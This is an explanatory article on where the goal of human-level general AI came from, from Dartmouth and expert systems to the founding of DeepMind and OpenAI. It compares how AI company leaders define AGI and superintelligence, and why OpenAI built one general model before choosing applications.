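# Human-Level General AI as a Company Goal, and How It Shapes Products

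## Where does the goal of human-level general AI come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all tasks. Several of the largest AI developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they are trying to build it. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, defines it as a hypothetical system at or above human level "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks" and warns that definitions differ between sources. People disagree about which tasks count, which people set the standard, and how well a system has to do.

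The goal of building human-level general AI is much older than the companies pursuing it, and it also predates the term AGI. Academic researchers set the goal in the 1950s and had mostly dropped it by the 1980s. A small group outside the mainstream took it up again in the 2000s under the name AGI. From that group, it made its way into the founding plans of DeepMind in 2010 and, in slightly different words, OpenAI in 2015.

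### Generality and skill

A narrow system is built for one task or a few related tasks. A general-purpose model is trained without a single intended use, so people can apply it to many tasks by instructing it or adapting it lightly. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, which is separate from how well it does each one. Much of the confusion about AGI comes from conflating the two.

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Musser uses a pocket calculator to explain the difference between skill and generality. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, so it has great skill but almost no generality. The first large language models, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, were barely articulate, yet a user could ask an early chatbot for a recipe, a translation or a limerick and get some attempt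 at each. These chatbots had little skill but wide generality. AGI in the ordinary sense needs plenty of both. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people, would need even more skill in nearly all fields. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" really mean superintelligence.

### From Dartmouth to expert systems

The field of AI began with the goal of general intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people on seven topics, none of which was an application. They started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts,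 solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. They acknowledged that the computers of the day might be too small and slow, but thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon then used the word "general" in the name of a program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). They presented it in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed the paper. To use GPS, a person first describes a subject as a set of objects and the operators that turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. GPS compares the current object with the goal object, finds the most important difference, and looks for an operator that reduces it. If the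 operator can't be applied yet, GPS sets a subgoal of making it applicable and works on that subgoal the same way.

Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated the method with a parent taking a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and wants is distance, which a car can change. The car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know the parent needs one, so the parent telephones them. GPS used the same procedure to prove theorems in symbolic logic, with inference rules as its operators. It also used algebraic identities to prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, in 33 goals and subgoals.

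They called the program "general" in a precise and fairly modest sense. Its problem-solving method was separate from the subject matter, so it could serve several subjects. But a person had to write out the objects, operators and differences for each new subject, and the three conceded that GPS had very little information about any subject. They expected that, beyond a point, most of the program's effort would have to go into discovering special tricks for particular fields, such as turning everything in trigonometry into sines and cosines. Simon was less guarded elsewhere. *GPS*, a chapter of a later programming textbook, quotes his declaration that "there are now in the world machines that think", but the program never got as far as real-world problems.

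At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg did have a real-world problem, and it led them away from generality. Their program DENDRAL worked out the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments left when an electron beam breaks the molecule up. Their 1971 paper, *On Generality and Problem Solving*, draws the distinction illustrated by the calculator and the chatbot. It defines generality as how broad a range of problems a program will attempt, and "expertness" as how good its answers are and what resources it uses to reach them.

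DENDRAL's first design was general. One component generated every chemically plausible structure for a given formula, and another predicted the spectrum each structure would produce, for comparison with the real one. The amino acid threonine has 238 plausible structures and leucine has 3,275, and each prediction took a lot of computation. Specialised rules for particular families of molecules made the program practical by using the spectrum to rule out most candidates before the program built them. For one class of problem, Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialised methods ran as much as thirty thousand times faster than the most general ones. DENDRAL ended up performing at an expert level on some families of molecules, but at the level of a novice "or worse" over most of chemistry.

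The Stanford group quoted Newell himself, who had by then written of "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power". They had not quite given up on generality. They ended with a variant of what people called the "big switch" design, in which a general system is a collection of specialists plus some way of choosing among them. But the slogan people took from DENDRAL was "knowledge is power", and in a note that Stanford's library keeps with the paper, Feigenbaum identified the paper as the first publication of that generalisation.

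A practical discipline followed, which Feigenbaum (1977) described in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* as the work of the "knowledge engineer", who applies the tools of AI research to hard practical problems that need experts' knowledge. This work produced expert systems, which are programs that apply a large stock of knowledge about one specific field. By the mid-1980s they had attracted enough excitement that Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, warned of unrealistic expectations and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. The strategy was application-first, meaning that developers chose a user's problem and then built or adapted technology to solve it. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a history by a later AGI researcher, Wang (2007) dates mainstream AI's move from general-purpose to special-purpose systems to the 1970s and 1980s, and attributes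 it partly to the recognised difficulty of the original problem. DENDRAL suggests a second reason, which is that specialising worked.

### A new name for the old goal

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. Gubrud (1997) feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would each set off an arms race, and needed a term for the kind of AI that could do so. The term described systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise called for human intelligence.

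For Gubrud, these AI systems had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Replacing people mattered because people get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse, which limited the scale and pace of arms production.

Nobody seems to have picked up the phrase "artificial general intelligence" from the 1997 paper. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* how it came into use a second time. Around 2002 he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title, "Real AI", was bound to annoy other researchers because it implied that their AI was not real. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General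 Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that every existing system was "weak", which did not suit a chess computer like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used the term for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The book came out in 2005 by Goertzel's account and in 2006 by Wang's. Goertzel was told about the 1997 paper only some years later.

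The two coinages do not mean quite the same thing. Goertzel granted that no real system would ever be totally general. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel wrote that an AGI need not solve every kind of problem but should have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". That is a standard for learning. Gubrud's was a standard for replacing human labour, and a system could meet either one without the other: a quick learner that no factory has any use for yet, or a tireless worker that learns nothing new on the job. (Formal definitions of intelligence, which some of the same researchers were working on, are a further matter.)

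A small dissenting community adopted the term. In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said that a main purpose of promoting it was to make it easier to attract money or volunteers to Goertzel's own projects. Bruce Klein, a futurist interested chiefly in human immortality, had looked for investors in that work with little success, and decided that AGI as a whole needed a higher profile first. In 2006 the two organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which Klein largely paid for. According to Wang, around 40 researchers came. Goertzel discovered there how many people had such ambitions, and even projects, but didn't discuss them openly for fear of damaging their reputations. Goertzel told Musser that in those years "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines.

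An annual AGI conference began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. The conferences were deliberately neutral about method, so participants shared an aim and very little else. Wang writes that many of them saw AGI as simply the original AI, with the "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had come to be called AI.

### From banner to company mission

Legg took the idea into business in 2010, when he, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Their aim was "solving intelligence" and then using it to solve everything else. They planned to build the general system first and apply it afterwards, the reverse of the order in knowledge engineering. A profile carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes Hassabis hesitating before he said "AGI" at the start of a talk on approaches to building it, at a San Francisco conference that August. The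 writer may have embellished the hesitation, but it fits what Goertzel said about the subject's reputation.

DeepMind's best-known early program learned to play 49 Atari video games from the images on the screen. The design and settings were the same for every game, but the researchers trained a separate copy for each one. The method was general, much as the General Problem Solver (GPS) was, but each trained copy was a narrow system. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, about a year before the full results were published.

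OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In their announcement, they said they aimed to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They wrote of "human-level AI" rather than AGI. They thought it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, a leading research institution should be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. OpenAI added the term AGI to its stated mission in its 2018 Charter, which defines it in terms of economically valuable work.

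Neither founding aim named a product or a customer. Both also had to attract staff and money, as Goertzel had wanted the AGI label to do. They are therefore good evidence of what the founders hoped to be known for, but weaker evidence of what the companies would build.

### How one language model came to serve many tasks

Large language models made the goal look achievable for a business. Developers train one on an enormous body of text by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. The task is as narrow as chess, but doing it well draws on many abilities because text contains traces of nearly everything people do with words. Predicting what follows "the capital of Mongolia is" requires a fact, predicting the last line of a worked sum is easier for a program that can do the sum, and predicting the English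 half of a bilingual page amounts to translation. Agüera y Arcas argued to Musser that next-word prediction demands grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and that a model that has acquired both can take on an "open-ended" set of requests. The trained model still only continues text, so a user gives it a task by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer, without changing the program.

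In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, made many people take the goal of human-level general AI seriously. Until then, researchers usually trained a model on text and then trained a separate copy for each task, often on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's researchers skipped the second step. They put an instruction and some worked examples, usually between ten and a hundred, into the prompt and left the parameters unchanged. The same model could then translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words and do arithmetic. Its performance was uneven, and it got essentially all two-digit additions right but only about one in ten five-digit additions. Still, GPT-3 needed only a few lines of English for a new task, whereas GPS had needed a person to write out objects and operators for every new subject, and DENDRAL had needed a chemist's rules for each family of molecules.

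## What do the leaders of AI companies mean by it?

Leaders of AI companies describe their goals so differently that a system could meet one standard and fall far short of another. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a system with every ability of the human mind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the term AGI and lists capabilities instead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft both talk about superintelligence but mean quite different things by it.

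### The Charter definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI didn't explain the definition any further in the Charter, so its scope depends on how one reads each phrase.

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that gives excellent answers but needs a person to choose every next step. A program that drafts a flawless contract on request wouldn't qualify, but one that also interviews the client, negotiates the changes and reports back might. The Charter doesn't say how long a system must work alone or how much supervision it can have, so "highly" could mean an afternoon alone or a year. It is also unclear whether autonomy means what a system could do or how people use it. Suppose a hospital has a system that could safely work alone, but makes a doctor approve every decision. If only actual use counts, the approval rule keeps the system from being AGI.

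The plural "systems" may be ordinary grammar, but read literally, it allows a collection of specialists, with one program for accounting, one for radiology and one for driving. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford discussed this "big switch" design in 1971. The definition doesn't require any single system to be general, even though "general" is in the name.

"Outperform" sets a higher bar than "match", but OpenAI didn't specify which humans or what measure. Doing better than an average bookkeeper is much easier than doing better than the best one in the country. It's also unclear whether speed and price count alongside quality. A translation program might write slightly worse prose than a professional, but in two seconds and for a fraction of a cent. A hotel would probably choose the program for its breakfast menu, while a literary publisher wouldn't choose it for a novel, and the Charter's wording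 allows either standard.

The meaning of "most" depends on how work is measured. Suppose an economy has ten workers. Seven do manual work and earn $30,000 each, and three work at computers and earn $100,000 each. A system that outperforms people at all computer work and no manual work outperforms them at most work if work is measured by wages, since the computer workers earn $300,000 of the $510,000 total, or 59%, but not if it is measured by the number of workers, since they are only three of the ten.

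"Economically valuable work" includes physical work, since people pay roofers, nurses and fruit pickers, and the Charter doesn't exempt jobs that need a body. But the Charter says "most" such work, so a system with no body could qualify as AGI if computer work makes up more than half of the total. The phrase excludes unpaid activities, such as raising one's own children or working on a theorem for pleasure. Like Gubrud's 1997 definition, the Charter's definition doesn't require consciousness or any resemblance to a brain.

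Which work counts as valuable also changes over time. When a machine starts doing a job for almost nothing, the price of that job falls and people move to jobs that machines do badly. A test based on currently valuable work therefore gets harder to pass as systems improve, while a system could pass a test based on the work of 2018 by mastering jobs that hardly anyone is still paid to do.

OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI did not say who would decide what counted as success or estimate the odds of it, and left those details to case-by-case agreements. Microsoft and OpenAI later made contractual rights depend on the term AGI too.

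### Altman's later wordings

In a 2023 statement about preparing for AGI, OpenAI defined it more loosely than before, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The description no longer mentioned work, autonomy or economic value. "Smarter" refers to ability, so a system could meet this description without doing anybody's job.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, loosened the definition again in February 2025. In *Three Observations* he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said it generally means a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". "Human level" is weaker than "outperform", and "many fields" is weaker than "most economically valuable work". A system as competent as an ordinary professional in a few dozen subjects would seem to meet this definition.

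Altman had already been playing down AGI's effect on the world. The Verge reported that at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, he predicted that "AGI can get built, the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", with a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence. This is much more plausible under the 2025 definition than the 2018 one, since machines that outperformed people at most paid work would surely change a great deal. Altman's explanation was that he expected society to take longer to change than people thought. That could delay the disruption, but The Verge's interpretation, that OpenAI's idea of AGI had become less grand, fits the change in wording.

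### Hassabis and everything a brain can do

Hassabis has the most demanding definition of AGI. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he said that AGI means a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", adding "and I mean all" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*).

Under Hassabis's definition, the system has to be able to come up with an important new conjecture in mathematics, not just prove one. In physics it has to be capable of a theory like general relativity, and in art it has to be able to create a new genre rather than a pastiche of old ones. It has to plan over years, like a student who takes a degree to get a better job a decade later. Hassabis called learning "almost a defining feature", because to him "general" means being able to learn new knowledge in any domain. He then added "physical intelligence",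 with elite athletes as his example, which makes robotics part of the test.

Kantrowitz objected that a system like that would be superintelligent. "Of course not," Hassabis replied, because Einstein and Feynman did such things with ordinary human brains. He reserves the term "superintelligence" for systems that can do what no brain can, such as think in 14 dimensions. In another interview, which Versolexis transcribed, he said he uses the brain as the standard because it is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible.

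That answers Kantrowitz for each ability separately. But nobody has ever been Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic gymnast at once, so a single system that met the whole standard would surpass every person who has ever lived. Hassabis's own company, Google DeepMind, has used an easier test. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, collected competing definitions in 2026, and lists DeepMind's as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Because it says "most", a system could meet that definition without ever inventing a theory of physics.

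### Amodei and "powerful AI"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei used the term "powerful AI" for a model that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It could use all the tools available to a person working at a computer, from video to a mouse, more skillfully than the most capable people. It could take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and work on it independently, asking for clarification when necessary. It would have no body, but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

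The remaining two properties concern quantity. The developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together. Amodei summarizes the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A model this clever but so expensive that its owner could afford only one copy would not be powerful AI in this sense. The definition is unusual because the others describe only what a system can do. Including quantity suits the essay, which is about how quickly AI could accelerate science and the economy.

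In a footnote, Amodei explained that he found "AGI" imprecise and thought it had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He suggested "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another alternative. Elsewhere in the essay he complained about AI leaders who talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation, and warned against viewing "practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". (A country of geniuses arguably comes with some baggage of its own.)

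Amodei's substitute is more precise. Observers can check whether a model can use a mouse or work unattended for a week, and he explicitly ruled out physical embodiment. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is vaguer, because winners aren't equally good at everything and someone has to choose the relevant fields. The bar is also far above ordinary human level, at or near the border of superintelligence.

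### Three kinds of superintelligence

Zuckerberg's standard is about who controls the AI. His letter of 30 July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, describes an assistant that helps each person reach their own goals, create things and "be a better friend". He contrasted this with companies that he said want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole. His description of those companies is close to a hostile paraphrase of the Charter, although the Charter also commits OpenAI to distributing the benefits broadly. The letter sets no level of performance, so a model much less capable than Hassabis's AGI could serve as the helpful companion it describes.

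Zuckerberg was a little more definite a year later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He wrote of superintelligence "beyond human capacity" and predicted that its greatest contribution would be invention rather than automation. Each user would have an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, working for them around the clock. In most of the statement, he makes a political argument that millions of people should direct such agents, so that no company or government has all the power. The statement still gives no way to tell whether a given model is superintelligent.

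In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft's Suleyman (2025) wrote that people often see AGI as the point where AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that. He rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and described a narrower goal, "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems built around particular problems, mostly specific to one domain, with limits on their autonomy. His main example is medicine, where he reported that a Microsoft system diagnosed 85% of the difficult cases published as challenges by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for human doctors.

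This is superintelligence without much generality. Suleyman favors it for safety reasons, arguing that domain-specific systems are easier to contain and to align with human interests than a system designed to beat people at everything. He co-founded DeepMind to build the general system first, so his stated position is a substantial change. But he also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive, which does not seem to fit within a single domain.

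Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, uses both terms more conventionally. In a speech on 24 September 2025, published in full in English in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he described AGI as a system with "human-like general cognitive abilities" and said its purpose was to free people from 80% of routine work. He didn't specify whose routine work he meant or how to count it, so the figure is hard to use as a threshold. He called AGI a beginning, with superintelligence to follow. In his three stages, AI first learns from people, then acts in the world to assist them, and finally surpasses them by learning from raw data and improving itself. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), a commentary on the speech, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelised superintelligence, in an industry that usually talked about AI as a practical tool.

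Elon Musk's goal at xAI, which he started in 2023, is less clear. METR lists xAI among the companies that intend to build AGI, citing a VentureBeat report that Musk predicted "full AGI by 2029". That prediction includes a date but no standard for judging whether AGI has been achieved.

### The definitions compared

| Definition | Range of tasks | Which humans | Level of performance | Autonomy | Physical work | Who judges |
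| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Better | High | Counts towards the total | Not stated |
| AGI for Altman, February 2025 | Many fields | Not stated | Human level | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AGI for Hassabis, January 2026 | All cognitive abilities, including learning | The best in each field | Equal | Plans over years | Required | Not stated |
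| Powerful AI for Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | Most intellectual fields and all work done through a computer | Nobel Prize winners and the most capable people | Better | Hours, days or weeks | No body, but can control machines | Not stated |
| Personal superintelligence for Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Whatever the user wants | Humans in general | Beyond human capacity | Works continuously under the user's direction | Not stated | Not stated |
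| Humanist superintelligence for Suleyman, 2025 | Chosen domains, such as medicine | Experts in the domain | Expert level or better | Deliberately limited | Not stated | Not stated |
| AGI for Wu, 2025 | General cognition | Not stated | Human-like | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A hypothetical system is as good as an expert at everything people do on a computer, and can work unsupervised for as long as a project takes. It can't do manual work. It can use whatever it reads during a project but retains none of it afterwards, so it starts its hundredth assignment for a firm with no more information about the firm than it had when it started its first.

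Altman's 2025 definition easily covers this system. So does the definition METR adopted for its briefing, which is AI that automates most non-physical work at an expert level, including projects lasting months. Wu's definition probably covers it too. Forgetting everything is not very "human-like", but Wu put continual learning in his final stage, where AI surpasses people, so he doesn't seem to require it for AGI.

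Under the Charter, the system in the ten-worker economy is AGI if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by the number of workers. The system's poor memory matters only if it makes the work worse, which could happen in jobs where a person with five years at the firm is worth much more than an equally clever newcomer.

The system fails Hassabis's test because it can't retain what it learns or use a body. It may also fail on expertise if "expert" means a competent physicist rather than Einstein. Under Amodei's definition, the missing body doesn't matter, and the missing memory probably doesn't either, since another footnote in his essay counts temporary learning from the material in front of the model as learning. The system still falls short of his definition because an expert is not necessarily better than a Nobel Prize winner. If its developer raised it to that level and could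 run millions of fast copies, it would be powerful AI by Amodei's definition, but Hassabis would still not call it AGI.

By Suleyman's definitions, this system would be a medical superintelligence but not AGI. It isn't AGI because it can't lay a brick, so it doesn't match people at all tasks. But it could perform at expert level across the whole range of diagnosis and be strong at planning and prediction in clinics, which is how he described medical superintelligence. It still wouldn't be what he says Microsoft is building, because it is too general and too independent. It also wouldn't meet Zuckerberg's standard, because expert level is not "beyond human capacity", though it might make a very good personal agent.

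### How the vocabulary changed

Altman began to distance himself publicly from the term AGI in August 2025, around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report, he called it "not a super useful term" and thought rapid progress was making the concept harder to define. By October he was treating AGI as interchangeable with similar terms, describing the company's aim in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* as "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence, whatever it's called these days".

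In December, Altman proposed moving on from AGI. In his interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, he suggested that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He also said of AGI that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's Charter does define it. He offered a candidate definition of superintelligence as a system that does a better job than any person, even a person with AI help, as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory.

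OpenAI published new principles on 26 April 2026. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) opens with what AI could do for society and the danger of a few people holding too much power. Euronews (2026) compared the text with the Charter and found that AGI had shifted from the company's central concern to one part of a wider rollout of AI, although the mission of benefiting all of humanity remained. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

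OpenAI kept using the word. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models were "going to go to AGI". When the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked at the briefing whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman's phrase "spiritual concept" is also close to the religious language that Amodei had objected to two years earlier.

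Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About 'AGI'?* collected remarks from other executives who were also losing enthusiasm for the term. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called AGI "outdated", and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce called it marketing "hypnosis". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that AGI, as defined in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, would not arrive any time soon.

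### Did the goal move with the words?

According to Gizmodo, the companies were backing away from a promise that large language models could not keep. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, suspected a different motive. Enlightened Spectator reports that he told *Fortune* that calling the term useless helped a company "steer clear of regulation" while it went on building more powerful models. Unlike Gizmodo's explanation, his assumes that the companies were still pursuing the same goal and had changed only how they talked about it.

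Toner gave a less suspicious explanation. She compared AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance but spreads out as one gets closer. When every system was far from human level, the differences between definitions hardly mattered. But AI abilities turned out to be very uneven, so a system could meet some definitions while falling well short of others, as the imagined computer worker does. On this view, people who had seemed to agree discovered that they meant different things by AGI. That would explain why executives found the term awkward, but not why OpenAI's definition kept getting easier to meet.

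The leaders' own texts are a better test than their motives, and those texts don't show a general retreat from AGI. Gizmodo counted Dario Amodei's dislike of the term as part of the turn away from it, but he had published that view in October 2024, well before Altman's remark. In 2026, he repeated his six-part definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and his goal did not change. Hassabis kept the term and his demanding standard for it, and told Kantrowitz that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". He said in the Versolexis interview that DeepMind had always been "very consistent" in its definition. The company's phrase "most cognitive tasks" is a counterexample, because it sets a lower standard than his own.

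At OpenAI the charge is partly right. Its bar for AGI dropped between 2018 and 2025, from outperforming people at most valuable work to matching them in many fields, which made it easier to announce that AI had already passed it. But the company's ambition didn't drop. In 2023, OpenAI had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and written about a transition to superintelligence, so it didn't invent that goal later to replace a failed one. Altman's candidate definition of superintelligence, doing the top jobs in government, business and science better than anyone, also requires much of what the Charter had required of AGI, with a harder comparison. OpenAI seems to have kept most of its old standard for AGI and now calls it superintelligence.

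Suleyman changed the goal as well as the name. He described systems confined to particular domains rather than a machine that can do everything, so Microsoft could reach his target without ever building AGI. Neither of Zuckerberg's statements sets a threshold precise enough to show whether his personal superintelligence is also a change of goal.

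## Why build one general model instead of choosing applications first?

OpenAI started with a technology and then looked for problems it could solve, whereas most companies start with a customer's problem. The argument for this is that one general-purpose model can serve many uses, including some nobody has thought of yet, while its developer pays for most of the training only once. Whether this works better than building for each use separately depends on how many uses people find, how much each answer costs, and how often the answers are wrong.

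### Two orders of work

Suppose a company chooses its applications first. Its founders notice that tired doctors in emergency departments miss broken wrists, so they collect 100,000 wrist X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and train a model to mark the fractures. They test what share of fractures the model misses, ideally on X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. If it misses fewer than the doctors do, they sell it to hospitals. Then they pick another problem, such as broken ankles, and repeat most of the steps. Because they chose the customer before they had a model, they could find out early, before spending much money, if nobody wanted one.

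A general-first company gathers training data on as many subjects as it can, because it doesn't yet know what the model will be used for. Its researchers track progress on a wide range of tests, such as translation, arithmetic and programming. The company then releases the model so that outsiders can try it on their own problems. Some of these attempts fail and others become businesses, and the company uses what it learns to improve the model and decide which products to build itself. It may spend most of its money before it finds out whether hospitals, for example, want help with wrist problems, or whether the model is good at providing it.

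Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on John Collison's interview show Cheeky Pint that the company "did everything in reverse". A start-up is supposed to have a problem to solve, he said, but OpenAI pursued the technology "without any idea of how it would be applied".

Once OpenAI had GPT-3, it needed a product to keep raising money, and the staff wrote down about a hundred ideas. One was a medical product, which would have meant selling to hospitals and hiring doctors. Brockman objected that "you give up on the G in AGI". Then somebody suggested an API, an interface that let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. Customers could work out for themselves what the model was good for. Brockman thought this was probably the hardest project he had ever done, because it went against all his instincts as a builder and "felt totally doomed". One person told him they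 couldn't imagine anyone paying for the model's output, and he thought they might be right.

### The API launch of June 2020

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI released an API with a "text in, text out" interface for almost any task in English, and contrasted it with "most AI systems which are designed for one use-case" (OpenAI, 2020). Customers could put a few examples in the prompt or train the model further on their own data. This moved much of the work of fitting the model to a use from OpenAI to its customers.

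The companies that had tried the API before the launch had little in common. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* listed Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet, the legal research firm Casetext and the companion chatbot Replika, among others. When OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft later that year, it said it had received tens of thousands of applications for access. The applications showed a lot of curiosity but were weak evidence of demand, since the first two months were free.

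OpenAI said it was selling a product to help pay for its research and to learn what goes wrong when people use AI systems in the real world. It kept the model behind an API partly because it couldn't predict how people would use it. It could cut off a harmful customer, but it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. OpenAI's staff reviewed each proposed application before it went live. They considered open-ended applications riskier than those that restricted the topic, the length of the text or who could use them, so customers could improve their chances of approval by narrowing their use of a general-purpose model.

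Brockman believed the first paying user was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, though OpenAI had hoped for uses in medicine. He called GPT-3 "the world's best demo machine", meaning that people kept finding impressive things it could do but struggled to make it do them reliably. In his account, customers could build real businesses on the models only after OpenAI had released GPT-4 in 2023 and improved its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds.

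Brockman told this story after things had worked out. The 2020 announcement supports the basic order of events, though it contains no sign of doom. Companies that built a technology first and never found a use for it are rarely interviewed, so readers hear less about the cases where this approach failed.

### Does learning one task help with another?

Training a model on one subject can improve its performance on another, an effect researchers call transfer. For example, a model trained on chemistry learns pharmacy more easily. If transfer is strong, a company that wants a good pharmacy model should also train it on chemistry, and perhaps on many subjects that seem irrelevant.

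*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports a comparison between Intern-S1-Pro, a very large general scientific model, and Biology-Instruction, a model specialised in biology. After training on the same biological information, the general model scored 78.14 on a test about protein fluorescence, against 2.57 for the specialist, and 72.70 against 19.79 on a test about enzyme functions. But the general model was also larger, and its developers had rewritten the training text to be more fluent. A cleaner test would train two models of the same size, with and without the material from other subjects.

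Collison put the opposite view to Brockman, that AI tools often do badly because they try to be general. His example was speech recognition built for all voices instead of his own. Brockman partly agreed. He wanted models to have more of each user's context, but thought that "one base model that knows everything" was the best place to start. Most of the evidence fits Brockman's position better than the stronger claim that a general model is enough by itself.

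### The bitter lesson

Another argument comes from the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that general methods that use growing computing power have ended up the most effective "by a large margin". His essay is almost a direct reply to "knowledge is power", the slogan that people took from DENDRAL.

In Sutton's view, researchers had repeated the same pattern for 70 years. They build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes the program by using far more computation. The researchers' mistake is to plan as if computing power were fixed, which is roughly true over one project but badly wrong over a decade or two.

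Rich Sutton's first example in "The Bitter Lesson" is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers gave up on hand-designed features such as edges and let neural networks learn their own.

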